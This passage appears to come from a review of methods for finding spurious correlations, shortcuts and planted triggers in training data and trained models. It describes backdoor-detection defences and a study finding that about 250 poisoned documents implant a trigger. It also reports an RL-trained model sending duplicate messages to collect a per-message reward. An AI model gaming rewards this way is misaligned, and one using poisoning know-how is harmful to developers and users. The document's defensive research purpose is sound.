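Classification datasets allow a different kind of test because researchers have already documented shortcuts in several of them. Waterbirds, for example, contains bird photographs labeled "landbird" or "waterbird". Most landbirds appear in front of land and most waterbirds in front of water, so a classifier can score well by looking at the background. To detect this, researchers report worst-group accuracy, which is the classifier's lowest accuracy on any combination of label and shortcut, such as waterbirds on land.

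*Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues, 2024) presents BEE, a method that names such shortcuts. An earlier version was called WASP, and the current one appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. BEE interprets dense embeddings by comparing them with the embeddings of phrases.

For images, BEE uses CLIP, a model that places pictures and texts in the same space, so that a photograph of a forest lies near the word "forest". BEE trains a linear probe, a classifier with one list of weights w_k for each class k, on the embeddings. Each w_k starts as the embedding of the class's name, and training moves it towards whatever distinguishes the class in the data. If most landbirds in the data stand among trees, the weights for "landbird" will move towards "forest".

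To find out where the weights have moved, BEE needs a list of candidate concepts. It has a captioning model describe each image and extracts keywords from the captions, or takes them directly from the data if it consists of text. A language model and a dictionary of word relations then remove concepts that belong to one of the classes, such as names of birds. Each remaining concept c gets a score for each class,

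s(k,c) = w_k · M(c) − min_k′ w_k′ · M(c),

where M(c) is the embedding of the concept and the minimum runs over all the classes. A concept scores highly if it is much closer to one class than to the class it fits worst. With only two classes, the score is simply the gap between them. BEE sorts the scores, smooths the resulting curve and draws a straight line from its first point to its last. It cuts off the list where the curve lies furthest below the line.

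On Waterbirds, the method listed "forest", "bamboo" and "grass" for landbirds and "lake", "boat" and "lifeguard" for waterbirds. To test whether these lists were useful, Păduraru and colleagues added the concepts to the descriptions that CLIP matches to images when classifying without further training. Worst-group accuracy rose from 35.2% to 50.3%, compared with 46.1% to 48.1% for three earlier methods of naming shortcuts. The gain over those methods is small, and the test is indirect, since almost any list of land and water backgrounds would help.

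Another experiment gives better evidence that the particular concepts matter. The team removed every example that contradicted the shortcut, so that all landbirds in the training data appeared on land and all waterbirds on water. They then trained probes with a penalty that keeps the classes equally close to each concept on a list. Worst-group accuracy was 43.2% without the penalty, 46.6% with randomly chosen concepts, and 57.9% with BEE's concepts. This setting resembles Tulu-3's post-training data, where few examples use elaborate language without asking for code. If the test data had the same gap, a method that looks for shortcuts in a classifier's mistakes would miss this one because it would cause no mistakes, but the drift of the weights would still be visible.

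The results on text are harder to interpret. CivilComments is a large collection of online comments whose documented shortcut is the association between mentions of demographic groups and toxicity. Adding BEE's concepts raised worst-group accuracy from 33.1% to 53.2%, but average accuracy fell from 80.2% to 71.0%. The concepts the paper highlights for offensive comments include "hypocrisy", "troll" and "hate", and none names a demographic group. Words like "hate" are arguably part of what makes a comment offensive, so it isn't clear that a classifier should ignore them. The list does contain something useful, because in the experiment without counterexamples, the penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 18.6% to 31.3% with BEE's concepts, compared with 19.1% with random concepts.

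MIMIC-CXR is a collection of medical notes on chest examinations, and the classifier had to decide whether each note reports a pathological finding. BEE linked phrases such as "chest examination" and "chest radiograph" to the label "no finding". Păduraru and colleagues explain that notes with a finding name the disease, while notes without one often just say that the examination showed nothing wrong. They then wrote a sentence that contained both phrases and said the examinations had found disease. The classifier labelled it "no finding". Adding "chest examination" to every note in the dataset lowered the share of real findings that the classifier detected by 2.2 percentage points. The phrase therefore affects the classifier, but much less on average than the single sentence suggests.

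Because BEE relies on an embedding model, a shortcut it finds could come from that model instead of the dataset. Păduraru and colleagues can't fully separate the two, but they have some evidence from ImageNet, where BEE linked firemen to the class "fire truck". A fine-tuned CLIP model recognised the bird in all of 1,000 generated pictures of a peafowl. When the pictures also contained firemen, it recognised the bird in only 5.3% and classified 93.4% as "fire truck". Other ImageNet classifiers unrelated to CLIP also became less accurate on these pictures, though by very different amounts. Accuracy fell to 4.6% for AlexNet, an early network, and to 81.5% for Swin-B, a more recent one. The association with firemen is therefore probably in ImageNet.

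### Patterns written as executable rules

BEE can name only concepts that appear as phrases in the texts or captions, so it would have trouble with a feature such as "the answer contains more than five list items". *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) expresses each candidate as a code rule that returns true or false for any text. The rules can count words, compare two sentences or check the layout, and they always give the same result for the same text.

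To write the rules, a language model reads small batches of training examples without their labels and proposes recurring patterns that the task doesn't require. Another model checks whether each rule matches its description, and the first model rewrites the faulty ones. After removing duplicates, UNMASK runs every rule on the training data and tests it against every class with Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of an association at least as strong as the one observed if the pattern and the class were unrelated. A correction for multiple tests limits the expected share of false discoveries. Associations that pass must pass again on data that UNMASK had set aside.

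The search over pairs of latents has no such replication step, but one would be easy to add. An auditor could keep only the pairs that also pass the cutoff in a fresh sample. This would remove many coincidences without excluding latents for being rare.

A pattern that predicts a label in the data might still have no influence on the classifier. UNMASK first looks at examples where the pattern is present but the true label is a different one. If the classifier predicts the associated label unusually often in these cases, it may be relying on the pattern. Next, GPT-4o edits texts to remove the pattern while keeping the meaning that determines the label. The rule itself confirms that the pattern is gone, and a model from another company checks that the label still fits. For an original text x and its edited version x′, the effect is

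Δp = p(y | x′) − p(y | x),

where p is the classifier's probability for the associated label y. If the average of Δp is clearly negative, removing the pattern made the classifier less confident in the label, and Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that the classifier was using it.

UNMASK was tested on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Researchers had long known that negation in the second sentence predicts contradiction and that shared words predict implication. UNMASK selected ten patterns, including these two. The edits showed that BERT, a widely used text classifier, relied on nine of the ten, and that its successor RoBERTa relied on six.

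One of the ten patterns was "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second. The odds of the contradiction label were ten times as high with this pattern as without it, yet neither classifier relied on it. Even a strong correlation in the data can therefore fail to become a shortcut, and two models trained on the same data can learn different shortcuts.

Sentiment classification served as a control. In two sets of film reviews, UNMASK found words that strongly predicted a positive or negative label, but replacing them without changing the sentiment had almost no effect on BERT. None of the 13 patterns that UNMASK could test this way counted as a shortcut. Ravuru and Srivastava had expected this, because such words are part of how a review expresses its sentiment. The control covers only one classifier and one training run, but it shows that testing with edits can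 rule out a strong correlation as a shortcut.

On CivilComments, UNMASK also selected ten patterns. Six contained words for demographic groups, and together they covered all but two ("male" and "female") of the eight groups that the dataset annotates. A simpler method that ranked single words by pointwise mutual information with the label returned only insults and found none of the eight groups. The auditor had not named the groups in either case, so UNMASK found a documented shortcut through open search.

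The patterns also helped correct the classifier. When Ravuru and Srivastava retrained BERT's last layer on groups balanced by these patterns, worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0% to 71.8%. Groups based on single words that had passed the same statistical tests gave 68.2%. With another correction method, however, UNMASK's patterns gave 66.0%, compared with 69.3% for the ten top-ranked words. Accuracy after retraining also depends on the correction method, so the recovered groups are clearer evidence that the search works.

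The edits did not always preserve the correct label, though 94 of the 100 checked did. When several patterns occurred in one text, GPT-4o usually removed them together, so Δp can overstate the effect of any single pattern. A rule written in code also can't capture tone, topic or style as easily as a latent can.

### Steps that need class labels

BEE and UNMASK do not require anyone to name the shortcut in advance, but both need a label that the shortcut predicts. The table shows where each method uses labels.

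| Step | BEE | UNMASK |
|---|---|---|
| Propose candidates | Uses no labels | Hides the labels from the language model, but draws a sample balanced by class |
| Filter candidates | Uses class names to remove concepts that belong to a class | Uses labels to test each pattern against each class |
| Find what the classifier learned | Uses labels to train the probe | Uses labels to find examples that contradict the pattern |
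| Test the effect of a change | Uses labels to measure accuracy | Uses the classifier's probability for the associated label |

Neither method requires labels for the shortcut itself, such as the background of each photograph. The search over pairs of latents requires no labels at all, but it involves checking far more pairs.

SFT data for a chatbot has no classes, so an auditor would have to create them. For Tulu-3, the label could be whether a response contains "I hope it is correct". UNMASK should then do well, because the "1.", "2." layout of the prompts is easy to write as a rule. But the auditor must already know about the phrase to choose this label. An auditor could combine the methods by using latents to find an odd phrase in the responses, then using rules to find which features of the prompt correlate with it.

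Preference data comes with usable labels. Ravuru and Srivastava applied the first part of UNMASK to RewardBench2, a benchmark of human preferences, where it found patterns in length, formatting and refusal. They had no model to test in this case, so the results concern only the data.

### Planted triggers in classifiers

Security researchers have also run tests with a known answer, in which they plant a trigger in some training examples and check whether a defence can find those examples. Two influential defences from 2018 search the activations of a classifier trained on the suspect data. Both rely on the observation that the classifier assigns clean examples to a class because of their real content, but altered examples because of the trigger. The two groups should therefore produce different activations even though they have the same label.

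Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, take the activations of the last hidden layer for every training example and group them by label. Within each group, they reduce the activations to a few dimensions and split them into two clusters with k-means, a standard clustering method. K-means also splits clean classes in two, so the defender has to judge whether each split is suspicious. One sign is that one cluster is much smaller than the other. The defender can also train a new classifier without the suspicious cluster and use it to classify the examples left out. If it assigns most of them to a different class, their labels are probably wrong.

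Tran, Li and Madry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, give each example a score instead. For the examples of one class, let R(x_i) be the activation for example i and R̄ the average over the class. They find the direction v in which the activations vary most, which is the top singular vector of the matrix with rows R(x_i) − R̄, and compute

τ_i = ((R(x_i) − R̄) · v)².

Examples far from the average along this direction have high scores. The defender removes the highest-scoring ones and retrains the classifier.

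This works only if the altered examples influence v. Suppose they make up a share ε of the class and their average activation differs from that of the clean examples by a vector Δ. They add ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² to the variance in the direction of Δ. With ε = 0.1, this is 0.09‖Δ‖², but with ε = 0.001 it is only about 0.001‖Δ‖². At the lower share, ‖Δ‖ would have to be about 9.5 times as large to add the same variance. If the altered examples add too little variance, v may follow some ordinary difference within the class, such as background colour, and the scores will pick out unusual clean examples.

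These defences return suspicious examples without naming the association, so the defender has to read the examples to find out what they have in common. The defences can have an advantage when the trigger is a meaningless string. An autoencoder trained on ordinary conversations is unlikely to have a latent for a string an attacker made up, but a model trained on the altered data is more likely to represent it. However, the defender must first train a model on data that may be harmful, and then divide the examples by class. Chatbot responses have no natural classes, so the defences don't transfer directly to a language model's training data.

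### How many examples a trigger needs

The lowest rate in Jiang and colleagues' tests, 0.1%, is not reassuring, because language models can learn a trigger from a smaller share of their training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens. They mixed in documents that contained a trigger phrase followed by random text, to teach the models to produce gibberish after the phrase.

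About 250 such documents were enough for every size of model, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. With 100 documents, the attack did not work reliably. For the largest model, 250 documents were roughly 0.00016% of the training tokens, a share more than 600 times smaller than 0.1%. In fine-tuning, success also depended on the number of altered examples rather than their share.

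A random sample of a pretraining corpus would therefore almost certainly miss the attack. If 250 of a corpus's 200 million documents are altered, a sample of 10,000 contains 0.0125 altered documents on average, and the auditor would have to sample 8 million to expect ten. The problem is easier in post-training data, which is smaller. In a dataset the size of Tulu-3's, 250 altered examples would make up about 0.027%. A sample of 10,000 would still contain too few of them, so the auditor would have to search the whole dataset.

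Searching all the data only partly solves the problem, because clean data can hide an association from the search without stopping the model from learning it. The table gives the NPMI of two latents that occur together in 250 planted documents. Each latent also occurs independently in 0.1% of the other documents.

| Documents in the dataset | Documents with each latent | NPMI |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 350 | 0.89 |
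| 1,000,000 | 1,250 | 0.61 |
| 10,000,000 | 10,250 | 0.30 |

With a cutoff of 0.8, the search would find the association only in the smallest of these datasets. Lowering the cutoff to 0.6 would barely be enough to find it in the dataset of a million documents. Yet all three datasets contain the same 250 documents, and based on Souly and colleagues' results, a model might well learn the trigger from any of the three datasets.

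The search works better if a latent responds only to the trigger. In the dataset of 10 million documents, the NPMI would then be 0.65 instead of 0.30, even if the behaviour still occurred in 0.1% of the other documents. If the trigger is a made-up string, an auditor could count rare strings directly instead of relying on the autoencoder to have a suitable latent. Searching each data source separately would also help if the altered documents all came from one source, because they would make up a larger share of that source than of the whole dataset.

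## Surveys of real text, preference data and training transcripts

Real datasets don't come with a list of their accidental associations, but an auditor can check each association that a search returns, usually by having a language model recount how often it occurs or by asking people whether they find it useful. An association can pass one check and fail the other.

### Comments and web text

Jiang and colleagues searched 5,000 comments from CivilComments and 5,000 texts from the Pile for pairs of latents with a high NPMI and dissimilar labels. In the comments, latents for offensive language occurred with latents for race, gender and religion. In the Pile, latents for a question-and-answer format occurred with latents for software, and biographical latents occurred with latents related to categories.

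The team read the texts to find out why. The questions and answers were in the style of Stack Exchange, a network of sites where programmers and others ask for help. The biographies were Wikipedia articles with category metadata. Stack Exchange and Wikipedia are both major sources of the Pile, so the search had found traces of how the dataset was assembled, even though it used no information about where each text came from.

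The CivilComments result matches the documented shortcut in that dataset. UNMASK had also found this shortcut, but it used the toxicity labels, which the search over pairs of latents did not. Because NPMI is symmetric, it does not show whether most comments that mention religion are offensive or most offensive comments mention religion.

The team checked the pairs by giving each latent a new label and recomputing NPMI from an LLM judge's marks. They call the result verified NPMI. Most of the broader correlations in CivilComments held up by this measure.

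They then computed verified NPMI for pairs from three other sources, and the pairs found with latents generally scored higher than pairs from any of them. The first source was 100 randomly chosen pairs of latents. Most scored low, which is reassuring because the judge's generous instructions might have led it to find correlations everywhere. The second was a correlated topic model, an older method that groups words into topics by how often they occur together and allows topics to correlate. Its pairs also tended to score low. Words that often occur together tend to end up in the same topic, so a strong association may never show up as a pair of topics. The third was a language model that proposed correlations batch by batch, as in the tests with planted associations.

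The recount can reveal a wrong label, but it is a poor test of whether a correlation arose by chance. If the judge reads texts from the sample the team had already searched, two concepts that appeared together there by chance will appear together again in the recount. A fresh sample would avoid this, and both datasets are large enough to provide one.

A recount can also weaken a finding. In August 2025, the same team searched 5,000 model responses from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Several pairs linked latents for storytelling with latents for offensive content. This suggested that much of the offensive text was fiction, probably because users had asked for it in that form. When an LLM judge labeled the responses for "offensive" and "narrative", the two occurred together, but the link was not very strong. Narrow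 latents can be closely linked even if their broader concepts are not, so an auditor should recount the concept that the final claim is about.

### True correlations and interesting ones

Several of the language model's own proposals also had a high verified NPMI. The table gives some examples from the two datasets.

| Proposed correlation | Dataset | Verified NPMI |
|---|---|---|
| Medical research and specialized medical terminology | Pile | 0.935 |
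| Legal documents and the names of courts or cases | Pile | 0.900 |
| Informal language and personal opinions | CivilComments | 0.827 |
| Environmental issues and doubts about the scientific consensus | CivilComments | 0.638 |
| Criticism of media bias and discussion of Russian interference | CivilComments | 0.000 |

The correlation between medical research and medical terminology is real, but an auditor would already expect it. The correlation between environmental issues and doubts about science has a much lower score but is more useful to someone who plans to train a model on the comments. The judge found no comment that combined criticism of media bias with Russian interference, although it read only 1,000 comments and could have missed a rare combination.

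Verified NPMI therefore measures whether a correlation is true but gives little indication of whether it is worth knowing. The comparison with the language model also favours the latents somewhat, because their pairs had already passed an NPMI cutoff of 0.6, while the language model never calculated a score. But the latent pairs also had to have dissimilar labels, and that filter would probably have removed the pairing of medical research with medical terminology.

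Jiang and colleagues report that the language model failed to find hypotheses similar to the ones they highlight. Their list of its proposals supports this for CivilComments, where it did not link offensive language to race, gender or religion, although it had named religion in the team's earlier run. The claim is too strong for the Pile. The language model proposed a link between software and a question-and-answer format, which scored 0.828, and one between descriptions of places and category metadata. Both are much the same as findings from the latents.

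Whether a finding is interesting depends on what the auditor already knows and what the developers intended, so researchers can't determine it from a count. They can instead ask people to judge the finding, or test whether it helps predict something.

### Features that predict human preferences

Each pair of responses in preference data comes with a vote, so researchers can test which features predict it. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) searched seven preference datasets for such features without specifying any in advance.

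They compute a dense embedding of each response in a pair and subtract one from the other. A sparse autoencoder then learns to rebuild these differences from 32 latents, about four of which are active for any one pair. A latent's value is positive when the first response has more of the feature and negative when the second does. They train a separate autoencoder for each dataset. They tried up to 128 latents, but the additional ones were more often redundant or hard to interpret.

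To label a latent, GPT-5 describes how the two responses differ in five pairs where the latent is strongly active. A smaller version of GPT-5 then reads 300 other pairs and marks which response fits the description better. The team keeps a latent only if these marks correlate significantly with the latent's values. On average, 19.6 of the 32 latents passed.

The last step is a logistic regression,

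P(first response wins) = s(α + β_j z_j + γℓ),

where z_j is the value of latent j, ℓ is the difference in word count, and s is the logistic function. People often prefer longer answers, and including ℓ keeps a latent from getting credit for length alone. The table shows some of the results. The third column gives the average change in the predicted chance of winning when a response has the feature, with length held constant.

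| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate (points) | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the user's request | −31 | 16% |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 | 45% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 | 13% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
| PRISM | Declines to give opinions on controversial topics | −14 | 20% |
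| Reddit | Uses slang or informal language | +7 | 10% |

LMArena is the newer name of Chatbot Arena. HH-RLHF contains comparisons collected to make chatbots helpful and harmless. In PRISM and Community Alignment, people talked to chatbots about topics related to their values. The Reddit data consists of comments compared by their upvotes. The other two datasets are PKU-SafeRLHF, which concerns safety, and Tulu-3's preference data.

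The sustainability result is a correlation that a developer would not want a model to learn. Dislike of environmentalism probably doesn't explain it, since 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. When Movva and colleagues read the pairs, they found that sustainability usually had nothing to do with the question. For example, one user asked how to build a website, and the losing answer recommended a host that runs on renewable energy. Such answers may be so common because, for Community Alignment, one model was told to write four responses with "diverse values". A model trained on the votes could learn to avoid sustainability even when a user asks about it.

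The refusals in LMArena needed a similar check for whether voters were objecting to refusals of harmless requests. In the pairs where the latent was most active, one model had correctly refused a toxic request and the other had often produced unsafe content. Voters overwhelmingly chose the unsafe answer.

Some preferences reversed between datasets. An LLM judge marked the same features in 10,000 response pairs from each dataset. Flippant jokes raised a response's chance of being preferred on Reddit and LMArena but lowered it in HH-RLHF. Developers often mix several preference datasets, so a model may be trained on contradictory signals that no one intended.

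### How well the preference features held up

Movva and colleagues tested the latents by using them to predict votes. They measured accuracy by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. The latents reached 0.672 on average. A reward model, a language model fine-tuned to predict which response people prefer, reached 0.766. The latents achieved 93% of the reward model's improvement over guessing on LMArena, but only 30% on HH-RLHF. This comparison gives a rough idea of how much a survey has missed, which the searches of CivilComments and the Pile could not provide.

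Community Alignment also includes some of the annotators' explanations for their votes, but the method never used these explanations. An LLM judge compared 5,000 of them with the four latents most active on each pair. In 60.4% of cases at least one latent matched the explanation, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive latents. Three outside researchers rated 47 of the strongest features. By the median rating, all 47 were clear and 41 were helpful for understanding what people prefer.

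The team also compared their method with Inverse Constitutional AI, which has a language model propose principles from individual pairs and then groups the proposals. They took the top ten features from each method on each of five datasets. Of each method's 50 features, 43 from latents significantly predicted the votes, compared with 28 from Inverse Constitutional AI. The latents tended to be more specific, and only they captured the preference for unsafe answers on LMArena. When the team put both sets into the same regression, each still contributed significant features, so an auditor could benefit from running both methods.

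The method has two gaps that matter for finding triggers. It embeds only the responses, so it can find features that win votes but not the kinds of prompt those features are associated with. Adding the prompt barely improved the predictions on average, though it helped more on HH-RLHF, where AUC rose from 0.647 to 0.674. The team also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding, which would have removed any phrase that appears only in answers to maths problems, like "I hope it is correct".

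### Training transcripts from Diplomacy

In reinforcement learning, a model generates its own training data. It attempts a task many times, and training makes the actions from higher-scoring attempts more likely. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for behaviours that became more or less common as Alibaba's open model Qwen3-235B learned to play Diplomacy. Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for territory, negotiate, and form and break alliances.

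The main analysis covered 900 transcripts from a run in which the model improved. Each was about 50,000 tokens long, so the team split them into overlapping pieces of 1,024 tokens. They used Gemma 3 27B as the reader model, with an autoencoder of about 262,000 latents. They kept only the activations on the model's own output, combined them for each transcript, and calculated how strongly each latent correlated with the training step. They chose this outcome in advance without specifying which behaviours to look for.

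Many latents meant little on their own, so a language model rated how interesting each one was, dropped those with low ratings and grouped the rest into broader hypotheses. For comparison, a second language model summarized each transcript and then each batch of summaries, and a third proposed hypotheses from the batch summaries.

The latents detected the model's small habits, such as adopting a Napoleonic persona with royal titles, switching to foreign languages and correcting itself with "Wait". The summaries described longer patterns, such as a growing focus on attacking Germany and fewer errors with the game's tools.

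One latent led the team to discover an unexpected side effect of training. The model received a small reward for each message it sent, and it had learned to send duplicates. While looking into this, the team noticed that the model also wrote duplicate diary entries, which earned no reward. A plain text search confirmed both patterns. This check, which did not depend on any label or judge, is the most convincing verification in the paper.

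The other checks gave conflicting results. The table compares the hypotheses by source. The expert ratings are averages on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Source of hypotheses | Experts found helpful | Experts found clear | Significantly helped LLM judges | Raised accuracy of human participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 0.90 | 0.86 | 3 of 14 (21%) | 1 of 6 |
| Single latents | 0.63 | 0.72 | 9 of 20 (45%) | Not tested |
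| Grouped latents | 0.85 | 0.83 | 26 of 29 (90%) | 7 of 12 |

The experts were three developers of the Diplomacy training environment. They did not know where each hypothesis came from, and they rated the summaries highest.

The LLM judges saw two 250-token passages, one from early in training and one from late, and had to tell which was which, with and without the hypothesis. The short passages put hypotheses about long-term strategy at a disadvantage. The team also selected one passage because it showed the behaviour and picked the other at random. If the hypothesis is that royal titles increase, and only the late passage contains them, the judge will answer correctly even if the titles are only slightly more common late in training. The test is therefore better evidence that a label fits its latent than that the behaviour changed.

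In an appendix, Yan and colleagues report that the judges' accuracy rose by an average of about 8 points for both latents and summaries. When they drew both passages at random, the gain was 7.0 points for latents and 8.3 for summaries. These averages are hard to reconcile with the gap between 90% and 21%.

In the second user study, 32 volunteers did a similar task. Without a hypothesis, they were right about 48% of the time, which is close to chance. A hypothesis about dividing the map into spheres of influence raised accuracy to 100%, and one about imperial role-play raised it to 83%. With a hypothesis about foreign languages, accuracy was only 20%, partly because several of the pairs contained no foreign language. The paper concludes that some hypotheses that seem helpful may make people less accurate. However, the study collected only 277 answers for 18 hypotheses, split between people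 who saw the hypothesis and people who didn't, so the accuracy for each hypothesis rests on roughly eight answers. Some of the low scores could easily be due to chance. The results still show that people's ratings of a hypothesis are a poor guide to whether they can use it.

To test whether the behaviours they had found were useful in the game, the team added ten hypotheses from grouped latents to the instructions of an untrained Qwen3 model playing France. Its average score rose from 38.20 to 43.65, a gain of 14.2%. The paper describes ten games with the added instructions and ten without, and reports t = 2.91 and p = 0.006. With ten games each, however, the published averages and spreads give t of about 2.06 and p of about 0.05. The reported values fit twenty games each. The team did not compare the hypotheses with ten other pieces of strategic advice, so the gain might not depend on these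 particular hypotheses.

Comparing the run with a failed one revealed more about what the model had learned. The two runs had similar rewards until batch 9, but from batch 6 onward a simple classifier based on 20 latents could distinguish their transcripts well. The difference came mostly from a single latent for correctly using the tool that ends a phase of the game, which only the successful run had learned to do. With only one run of each kind, it is unclear how often latents would give such an early warning.

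### Missed correlations and untested effects

None of these surveys measured how many correlations it missed. The number could be large, since the latents and the summaries of the Diplomacy transcripts overlapped little. For Community Alignment, raising the number of latents from 32 to 128 increased the distinct features from 24 to 72. Larger autoencoders did not predict votes better across the seven datasets, so a good AUC does not mean that a survey is complete. A rare feature hardly affects overall accuracy, even if it would make a serious trigger.

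The surveys of existing datasets also can't show whether a model would learn the correlations they found. In the tests on MNLI, two classifiers both ignored a pattern that strongly predicts a label. For preference data, Movva and colleagues can't be sure that their features caused people's votes, but they point out that a model can learn a feature that only correlates with the votes. Sustainability may be such a feature in Community Alignment.

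The Diplomacy transcripts come from the model during training, so they show behaviour that it acquired, but not what caused it. The duplicate diary entries earned no reward. They could plausibly be a by-product of the duplicate messages, but this explanation is untested. The team could test it by retraining the model without the reward for messages and checking whether the diary entries still multiply. For data that a model has yet to learn from, the equivalent is to train on it and test the result. Jiang and colleagues did this with prompts for Tulu-3, and Movva and colleagues did it by changing votes and retraining a reward model.

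## From a correlation in the data to a trigger in the trained model

Jiang and colleagues searched 10,000 examples from Tulu-3's SFT data by scoring pairs of prompt and response latents. Prompt latents for maths, lists and LaTeX (a markup language for formulas) were correlated with response latents for hope. They then asked the trained model new questions and found that it had learned to write "I hope it is correct", mainly when a question had several parts and involved a character, and sometimes in answers about coding.

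Murray and colleagues worked in the opposite direction. They searched trained models for unwanted behaviour and then, where the training data was public, looked for examples that could have caused it. This can reveal failures that nobody would have predicted from the data, but it requires a trained model.

### From "hope" to five candidate features

The labels alone did not explain the association. The team found the repeated closing phrase only by reading examples that activated both kinds of latent. They also asked a language model to find correlations, and it did not find this one. The phrase occurs in more than a tenth of the full data, so rarity can't explain the failure. A batch of 1,000 examples, the size the team used in other tests, would include over 100 with the phrase.

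The team next compared parts of the dataset with each other to find which properties of the prompts were correlated with the phrase. They arrived at five candidate features, including a question in several parts and the presence of a character. They checked that the maths prompts in the sample whose responses contain the phrase have these features.

Counting could not narrow the list much further, because the features overlap. GPT-4o wrote many of Tulu-3's maths problems to suit an imagined person, so characters may well appear in the same problems as formulas and numbered parts. Suppose every example with the phrase has both a character and two parts. A model could learn to use the phrase after a character, after two parts, or only after both, and each rule would fit those examples. Finding out which rule the model learned requires testing it on prompts that contain one feature without the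 other.

### Tulu-3's answers to new prompts

The team wrote new prompts that varied the five features and had Tulu-3 answer them. Tulu-3 used the phrase when a maths prompt had several parts and a character, and less often when it had a single part and no character. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's chat model built on the same pretrained model, never used the phrase.

Intermediate-level coding prompts also triggered the phrase if they had several parts and a character. This is the most informative result, because the team had found the phrase in answers to maths problems, and a model that had only learned to end maths answers this way would not do the same for code. Jiang and colleagues conclude that Tulu-3 had also learned to associate lists and characters with the phrase.

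An auditor who tested only maths prompts would have confirmed the trigger but described it too narrowly. Changing only one feature at a time is also risky, because two features may have an effect only in combination. Five features, each present or absent, give 32 kinds of prompt, few enough to test them all.

### The origin of the phrase

Jiang and colleagues learned from the paper by Lambert and colleagues that the phrase comes from a formatting instruction to the model that generated the data. The characters in the prompts probably come from the request for problems suited to imagined people. If so, the character and the phrase are unrelated in meaning and occur together because the same production process added both.

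It is unclear whether the developers wanted Tulu-3 to pick up the phrase. Murray and colleagues call it "completely spurious" and note that it does not affect the model's performance. Jiang and colleagues are more cautious, because somebody wrote the instruction on purpose. A fixed ending can be useful when producing data, for example by helping a program find the final answer in a long solution, and the developers may have wanted it only for that purpose.

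Maths questions with one part trigger the phrase less reliably than those with two, which would be surprising if the developers had wanted it in all maths answers. Some coding questions also trigger it, so they probably weren't trying to confine it to maths. They may have wanted the model to use the phrase, but it is hard to believe that they intended a rule about characters and numbered parts.

### What varying the prompts establishes

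A test of this kind compares how often a model shows a behaviour with and without a feature in the prompt:

effect = P(behaviour | feature added) − P(behaviour | original prompt).

Murray and colleagues use this difference to measure several of Tulu-3's behaviors. For example, they noticed that the model gives very short answers in some languages with little training data. To measure this, they translated short English questions into Malay and counted the short answers in each language. When asked in English how many planets there are, Tulu-3 listed all eight and added a remark about Pluto, but in Malay it gave only the number. Each question is compared with its own translation, so differences in topic and difficulty largely cancel out.

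A clear difference shows that the edit changed this particular model's behaviour, but it shows that the feature is a trigger only if the edit changed nothing else that matters. Adding a character to a maths problem also makes it longer and turns it into a story. To rule out length and story format as explanations, an auditor could instead add a passage of the same length about the weather, or a story without any people in it.

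The test does not show at which stage of training the model learned the habit. The comparison with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct makes it unlikely that every chat model built on the same pretrained model uses the phrase. But Meta's post-training could have removed a habit the pretrained model already had, so the comparison does not fully rule out pretraining as the source.

The SFT data is still the most plausible source, because the phrase is very specific and the model uses it under much the same conditions as those where it appears in the data. Confirming this requires removing the phrase from the examples and retraining, which Murray and colleagues later did. Retraining can also show how many examples a developer would have to change, which prompting cannot.

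### Role-play and personified objects

The same procedure gave a weaker result for OpenAI's models. When Jiang and colleagues tested the association between role-play and personified objects on 185 new prompts, newer models used personified objects more often, and GPT-5 did so in almost every answer.

This confirms a trend in how the models role-play, on prompts that the search had not used. It doesn't confirm that role-play is the trigger, because all 185 prompts asked for it, and newer models might personify objects in any kind of creative writing. The team could have tested that by asking for the same scenes without a character to play. The original association is some evidence that role-play is the trigger, since it came from a sample of general prompts, most of which presumably asked for something else.

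An auditor who studies only one kind of prompt can easily mistake a change in a model's general style for the effect of a trigger. From GPT-4.1 onwards, for instance, the models began to end answers with personalised offers to explore some detail further. The team found this by counting latents in the responses to general prompts, so no special feature of the prompt is needed to explain the change.

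The cause is also harder to establish than for Tulu-3. OpenAI has not published the training data, so outside researchers can't read the examples or trace the habit to an instruction. The developers may have wanted more vivid prose in role-play, or the habit may have come from people or models rating such answers higher.

### Searching for failures in a trained model

Murray and colleagues built a tool called SURF (Surfacing Unintended Response Failures) to find behaviour that a model shows in the wrong situations. The auditor writes a rubric that describes the behaviour and when it is inappropriate, such as contradicting a user who is right. SURF then searches for prompts that produce this behaviour. It needs only the model's answers, so it also works on commercial models whose weights and data are secret.

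The search combines short descriptions of prompts, called attributes, such as "The query is in Russian". The team extracted these from the prompts in Tulu-3's SFT data. A typical search proceeds as follows:

1. SURF draws up to five attributes, and a language model writes a prompt that has all of them. It makes about 360 prompts per round.
2. The model under test answers the prompts, and an LLM judge scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how badly it violates the rubric. A score above 70 means a clear failure.
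3. SURF saves the highest-scoring prompts from all rounds so far and uses their scores to choose attributes for the next round.

The weight of an attribute a is

w(a) = Σ_j s_j · 1[a ∈ A_j],

where s_j is the score of saved prompt j and A_j is the set of attributes used to write it. The term 1[a ∈ A_j] is 1 if the set contains a and 0 if it does not. Suppose two saved prompts with formal vocabulary scored 90 and 80, and one about cars scored 75. Formal vocabulary then has a weight of 170 and cars a weight of 75, so SURF will choose formal vocabulary more than twice as often in the next round.

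Scores usually stop improving after 5 to 15 rounds. Each search tends to settle on a different group of attributes, so the team usually ran 15 in parallel.

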